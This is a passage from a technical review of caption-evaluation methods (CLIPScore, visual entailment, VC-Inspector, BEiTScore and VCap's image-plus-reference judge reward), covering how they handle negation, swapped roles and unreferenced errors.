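How much this matters depends on how good the captioning model is. Among the facts that both captions state, let *a* be the share that the candidate gets wrong and *b* the share that the reference gets wrong. If the mistakes are independent and two wrong statements never agree, the share of contradictions in which the candidate is right is

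$$\frac{b(1-a)}{a+b-ab}$$

Suppose the references are wrong about 5% of facts. If the candidate is wrong about 20%, it is right in 17% of the cases where it contradicts a reference. That share rises to 49% if the candidate is also wrong about 5% of facts, and to 71% if it is wrong about 2%. References accurate enough to correct a weak model's captions can therefore introduce errors when used to correct a strong model's.

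### The image as premise

The obvious remedy is to check the caption against the image. *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2018) treats this as an entailment task with an image as the premise. Its dataset, SNLI-VE, replaces each SNLI premise with the photograph it describes and keeps the hypothesis.

An image can confirm or rule out many more statements than a sentence can. *VEglue* (2024) gives the hypothesis that a boy and a girl are in the picture. If the image shows only a boy, the label is contradiction, whereas a caption that mentions only a boy would leave open whether a girl is there too. Some statements remain neutral even with an image, such as the claim that the children are waiting for their father. In the basketball example, a photograph of the whole court would show whether anyone is with the man, but not whether the other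 player is his brother.

SNLI-VE inherits two weaknesses from SNLI. The workers who wrote the hypotheses never saw the photographs, so a detail that was neutral given the caption may be plainly true or false in the photograph. The label can also often be guessed from the hypothesis alone. In *Visual Entailment* (2019), a model that read only the hypothesis labelled 66.7% of the test pairs correctly, and one that also saw the image reached 71.2%. A classifier that sees the image can therefore still make little use of it.

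### CLIPScore

CLIPScore, which scored 87.2% on FOIL's planted object errors, uses similarity instead of labels. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. One network turns the image into a vector **v** and the other turns the caption into a vector **c**. The score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by a constant:

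$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\ 0\big)$$

CLIP's training raises the similarity between an image and its own text and lowers the image's similarity to the other texts in the same batch. A model can pick out a dog photograph's caption from captions about trains and cakes just by recognizing the word "dog", so it gains little from learning how "no" changes a sentence or who is chasing whom. CLIP also computes the caption's vector without using the image, so it can't check a particular word against the picture. CLIPScore can therefore fail as the overlap metrics do, by rewarding a caption that mentions the right concepts but gets a critical detail wrong.

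### Negation and swapped roles

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) tested CLIPScore and two other reference-free metrics on 80,530 sentences made from yes-or-no questions about images and their answers. Reversing the answer gave a false version of each sentence. CLIPScore averaged 0.457 for the true sentences and 0.450 for the false ones, and scored the false one higher in 41% of pairs. The other two metrics did about as badly.

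*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces a larger test called NegBench, with 79,000 examples from images, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, a model must choose the correct description of an image from four. Some descriptions say that an object is present, some say that one is absent, and some do both. The original CLIP chose correctly for 39% of the COCO images, compared with 25% for guessing, which was the best result among the similar models tested. Versions with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

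Some results were much worse than the average. On another image collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description said what was in the image, but only 3% of the time when it said what was not, far below chance. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer is "this image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers is "this image does not include a dog". To a model that ignores "not", the wrong answer fits the picture better because it names the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose such false denials.

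They also compared CLIP's vectors for phrases with and without a negation, and found that the two groups overlapped. A model trained only on text separated the two groups, so a single vector can represent negation if the training requires it. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions from a fixed template, failed differently, giving nearly the same vector to all negated captions regardless of which object was negated.

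Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on more varied examples: millions of captions that mention absent objects, and sets of one correct and three incorrect captions. Its accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. Training on the original captions of the same images lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negations, not the extra training. On video, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 44.9%, but the share of ordinary searches that returned the right clip in the top five results fell from 50.6% to 46.9%.

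Three 2026 papers address how CLIP models handle negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that CLIP's vector space already contains a direction for negation, and that shifting vectors along it helps CLIP handle negated searches without retraining. *HANCLIP* raised a standard CLIP model's combined score on NegBench's search task from 326 to 362. *Omni-NegCLIP* treats denying something present in the image and denying something absent from it as separate problems. A caption metric has to handle both, since the first kind of denial is false and the second is true.

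Word order is a second weakness. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) found that captions with scrambled words easily fooled CLIPScore. *BEiTScore* shows the same pattern with grammatical sentences. The larger version of CLIPScore scored the true caption higher in 96% of pairs when the error was a replaced object, but in only 62% when two objects had swapped places.

Models that take an image as input and generate text have also had trouble with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such models on 7,379 negated questions, and all seven model families did substantially worse on these than on the original questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. Newer models have since replaced these 20.

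### VC-Inspector

Another approach is to train an evaluator on captions with known errors. Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025), in *VC-Inspector*, did this for video. A language model listed the objects and actions in a human caption, then replaced a random number of them with plausible alternatives, such as "truck" for "car" or "jumping" for "standing". The target score depends on the share of items that it changed:

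$$s = 1-\frac{\text{changed objects and actions}}{\text{all objects and actions}}, \qquad \text{target} = \text{round}(4s+1)$$

"A man is playing basketball on a court" has three objects and one action. If one of these four items is wrong, *s* is 0.75 and the target score is 4 out of 5. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on 44,000 such captions, each paired with its video, to produce the score and a short explanation of which items are wrong.

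Rounding again dilutes errors in long captions. If one of a caption's nine objects and actions is wrong, *s* is 0.89 and the target rounds up to 5, the same as for a perfect caption. The error then appears only in the explanation.

The table shows how well several metrics agreed with human ratings of video captions that Shi and colleagues collected. The measure is Kendall's τ multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means the metric and the people ranked every pair of captions the same way.

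| Metric | No reference | One reference | Nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | – | 17.6 | 27.9 |
| CLIPScore | 22.3 | 27.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 34.7 | – | – |
| G-VEval, based on GPT-4o | 39.4 | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| VC-Inspector-7B | 42.6 | – | – |

VC-Inspector's scores matched human ratings better than CIDEr's did with nine references. But half of the rated captions came from other videos, so a metric can do well on this test without detecting single errors. On FOIL and a similar test for video, the smaller VC-Inspector model scored the true caption higher in more than 99% of pairs. The errors in those tests are replaced objects, one of the two kinds of error in VC-Inspector's training data.

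The smaller model's agreement was higher when the training captions had both wrong objects and wrong actions (38.0) than when they had only wrong objects (36.4) or only wrong actions (33.2). Without the explanations it was 34.3, so having to name the error apparently improved the score too. Roy Dipta and colleagues did not train the model on wrong attributes, spatial relations or order of events, and their method does not create negations.

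### BEiTScore

*BEiTScore* covers more kinds of error, but it works on images. Its model processes the image and caption together, so each word's representation can depend on what is in the image. The model has up to 675 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the large judge models in the paper's comparison, and needs about a thirtieth of their computation.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to distinguish true captions from false ones. A language model had written fluent false captions that gave wrong objects, attributes, action verbs, spatial relations or counts, swapped the participants' roles, or misquoted text from signs and labels in the image. A program added captions with shuffled or repeated words, and captions from similar images. In the second stage, the model learned to predict human ratings.

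The table compares the larger versions of both metrics. Every row except Winoground shows how often each metric scored the true caption of a pair higher.

| Test | CLIPScore | BEiTScore, ratings only | BEiTScore, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' roles swapped | 62.6% | 90.3% | 93.9% |
| Wrong action | 85.2% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Wrong count | 62.0% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Something present or absent | 73.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
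| Error late in a long caption | 0% | 73.7% | 90.7% |
| Winoground | 9.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% |

CLIPScore uses only about the first 77 tokens of a caption, so in the test with late errors it gave the true and false captions the same score, which counted as a failure.

Each Winoground example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A metric must match all of them correctly. Random scores would do this 16.7% of the time, and people do it 85.5% of the time. CLIPScore falls below chance, probably because it gives the two captions similar vectors, so one image tends to score higher with both. BEiTScore does much better but still fails on two thirds of the examples.

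Training on false captions barely changed agreement with human ratings. On one collection, Kendall's τ was 78.3 without that training and 78.8 with it, although accuracy on late errors rose by 17 points. A metric's correlation with ratings is therefore little indication of whether it can detect a single wrong word.

BEiTScore's training included no category of negation errors, yet it did very well on captions that say whether something is present, even without the first training stage. The ability may come from the starting model, which had learned to answer questions about images. This test covers only simple statements of presence and absence, so it does not show how BEiTScore would handle "a dog with no collar".

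### VCap: a reference and an image together

*VCap* combines both sources of evidence in a training reward. The reference is a *witness* that points to facts worth checking, and the image is an *adjudicator* that decides who is right. A judge model receives the image, the reference and the candidate, and looks for two kinds of problem:

- A fact in the reference is missing from the candidate. This counts as an omission only if the image supports the fact.
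- A claim in the candidate conflicts with the reference. This counts as an error only if the image also contradicts the claim.

The judge then gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward is

$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{txt}}$$

A caption with scores of 6, 8 and 9 gets 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.71. For video, the reward also adds a tenth of the judge's score for a description of a randomly chosen segment.

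A true detail that the reference omits creates no conflict, so it costs nothing. A false one creates no conflict either. Suppose that an image contains 50 facts, that the reference covers ten of them at random, and that the candidate is wrong about *k* random facts. The probability that none of the errors meets a fact in the reference is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{40-j}{50-j}$$

This is 80% for one error and 50% for three. Each further error lowers the expected reward, so making no errors is still the best strategy. *VCap* concludes from this that a weak reference slows learning but doesn't change the goal of training.

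That conclusion depends on the reference being a random sample of the facts, but real references favour prominent objects. The first references in this experiment also came from the same 8-billion-parameter model that was to be trained. If that model habitually overlooked street signs, its references would rarely lead the judge to check one. Unlike the formula, the judge's instructions also include checking whether the caption names objects that aren't in the image, so the judge may catch some inventions that the reference doesn't mention.

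Training raised the model's factuality score on one image test from 76.3 to 81.5, and a second round, with references from the first trained model, raised it to 86.4. GPT-5.4 scored 82.0. Human checkers reviewed possible errors in captions of 500 images and confirmed 494 false claims by the VCap model and 996 by GPT-5.4, even though VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words and GPT-5.4's averaged 372. The reward matched human rankings in a modest 61.1% of comparisons between two captions, even with ties counted as agreement.

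Results on video were mixed. In a test that puts questions to the caption, the share of questions that the caption covered rose from 71.7% to 83.0% after the first round, but the error rate also rose, from 11.8% to 14.0%. *VCap* attributes this to the larger number of claims, each of which can be wrong. But the figures show that the error rate is a share of the covered questions, so more claims alone would not raise it. The added details were less reliable, with about 72% of the added coverage correct (8.1 points), compared with 88% of the coverage before training.

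An experiment with images separated what the reference and the picture each contributed. One test measured factuality and coverage, and another measured precision and recall.

| What the judge saw besides the candidate | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Image only | 76.3 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Reference only | 81.4 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 56.5 |
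| Both | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |

Removing the reference did far more damage than removing the image. With only the image, the judge had to choose what to check, and the model learned to include less. ClaimDiff-RL's overall rating without a reference had a similar effect. The success of the reference alone is more surprising, since an untrained version of the same model wrote it. Details that a model gives consistently may be more likely to be true than those it mentions only once.

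### When the judge misperceives the scene

A judge that can overrule the reference can also do so wrongly. If it mistakes a basketball for a football, it can accept the caption with "football" and penalize the correct one, even when the reference is right. If it fails to detect a small object, it doesn't penalize a caption for omitting that object. And if the candidate and the reference share a mistake, they don't conflict on that point, so nothing prompts the judge to check it.

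An image check is worth having only if the judge settles conflicts more accurately than a rule of always siding with the reference. By the earlier formula, if references are wrong about 5% of facts and the candidate is wrong about 20%, that rule is correct in 83% of conflicts. If the candidate is as accurate as the reference, the figure falls to 51%. Judges that see the image therefore become more useful as captioning models improve, provided the judges can perceive what is in dispute. The video judge's AUC of 0.558 in CaptionBench suggests that this is far from assured.

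*VCap* illustrates the difficulty with captions of one training image, which shows three pedestrians on a pavement behind a flowering tree. The original reference describes them as walking from left to right, and the caption after one round of training reverses the direction. The caption after the second round describes three pedestrians and then a single one further to the right, as if there were four.

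### Cost, independence and coverage of errors

| | Reference only | Image or video only | Both, as in VCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | writing references once, then a small text model | a vision model for every caption, no references | references and a vision model |
| Wrong detail that the reference covers | caught | caught if the judge sees it | caught if the judge sees it |
| True detail that the reference omits | not verified | accepted if the judge sees it | no penalty |
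| False detail that the reference omits | not verified | caught if the judge sees it | caught only if the judge looks beyond the reference |
| Mistake shared with the reference | missed | caught if the judge sees it | usually missed |
| Omission | caught if the reference has the fact | judge must decide what matters | caught if the reference has the fact and the judge sees it |

Checking a caption against the image can be quick. On one graphics processor, the smaller VC-Inspector took 0.30 seconds per clip, slightly less than two similarity-based metrics. Large judges need much more compute, especially in training, where every update requires scores for many captions.

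Independence is harder to obtain. A person who writes a reference doesn't share the captioning model's blind spots, but an evaluator built from the same model may. Roy Dipta and colleagues used VC-Inspector's explanations to revise captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they had built VC-Inspector from. They had left the part that processes the video unchanged, so the captioner and the evaluator processed it in the same way. The revisions raised the score for events only from 58.2 to 58.6. Feedback from the untrained model lowered it to 18.8.

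To reduce image checks, an evaluator could run the text check first and send only neutral and contradicted claims to a judge that sees the image. If the reference entails 60% of the claims, this avoids 60% of the image checks. The judge would accept the claim about the real brother and reject the one about the invented brother, but any mistake copied from the reference would pass because that claim would never be checked against the image.
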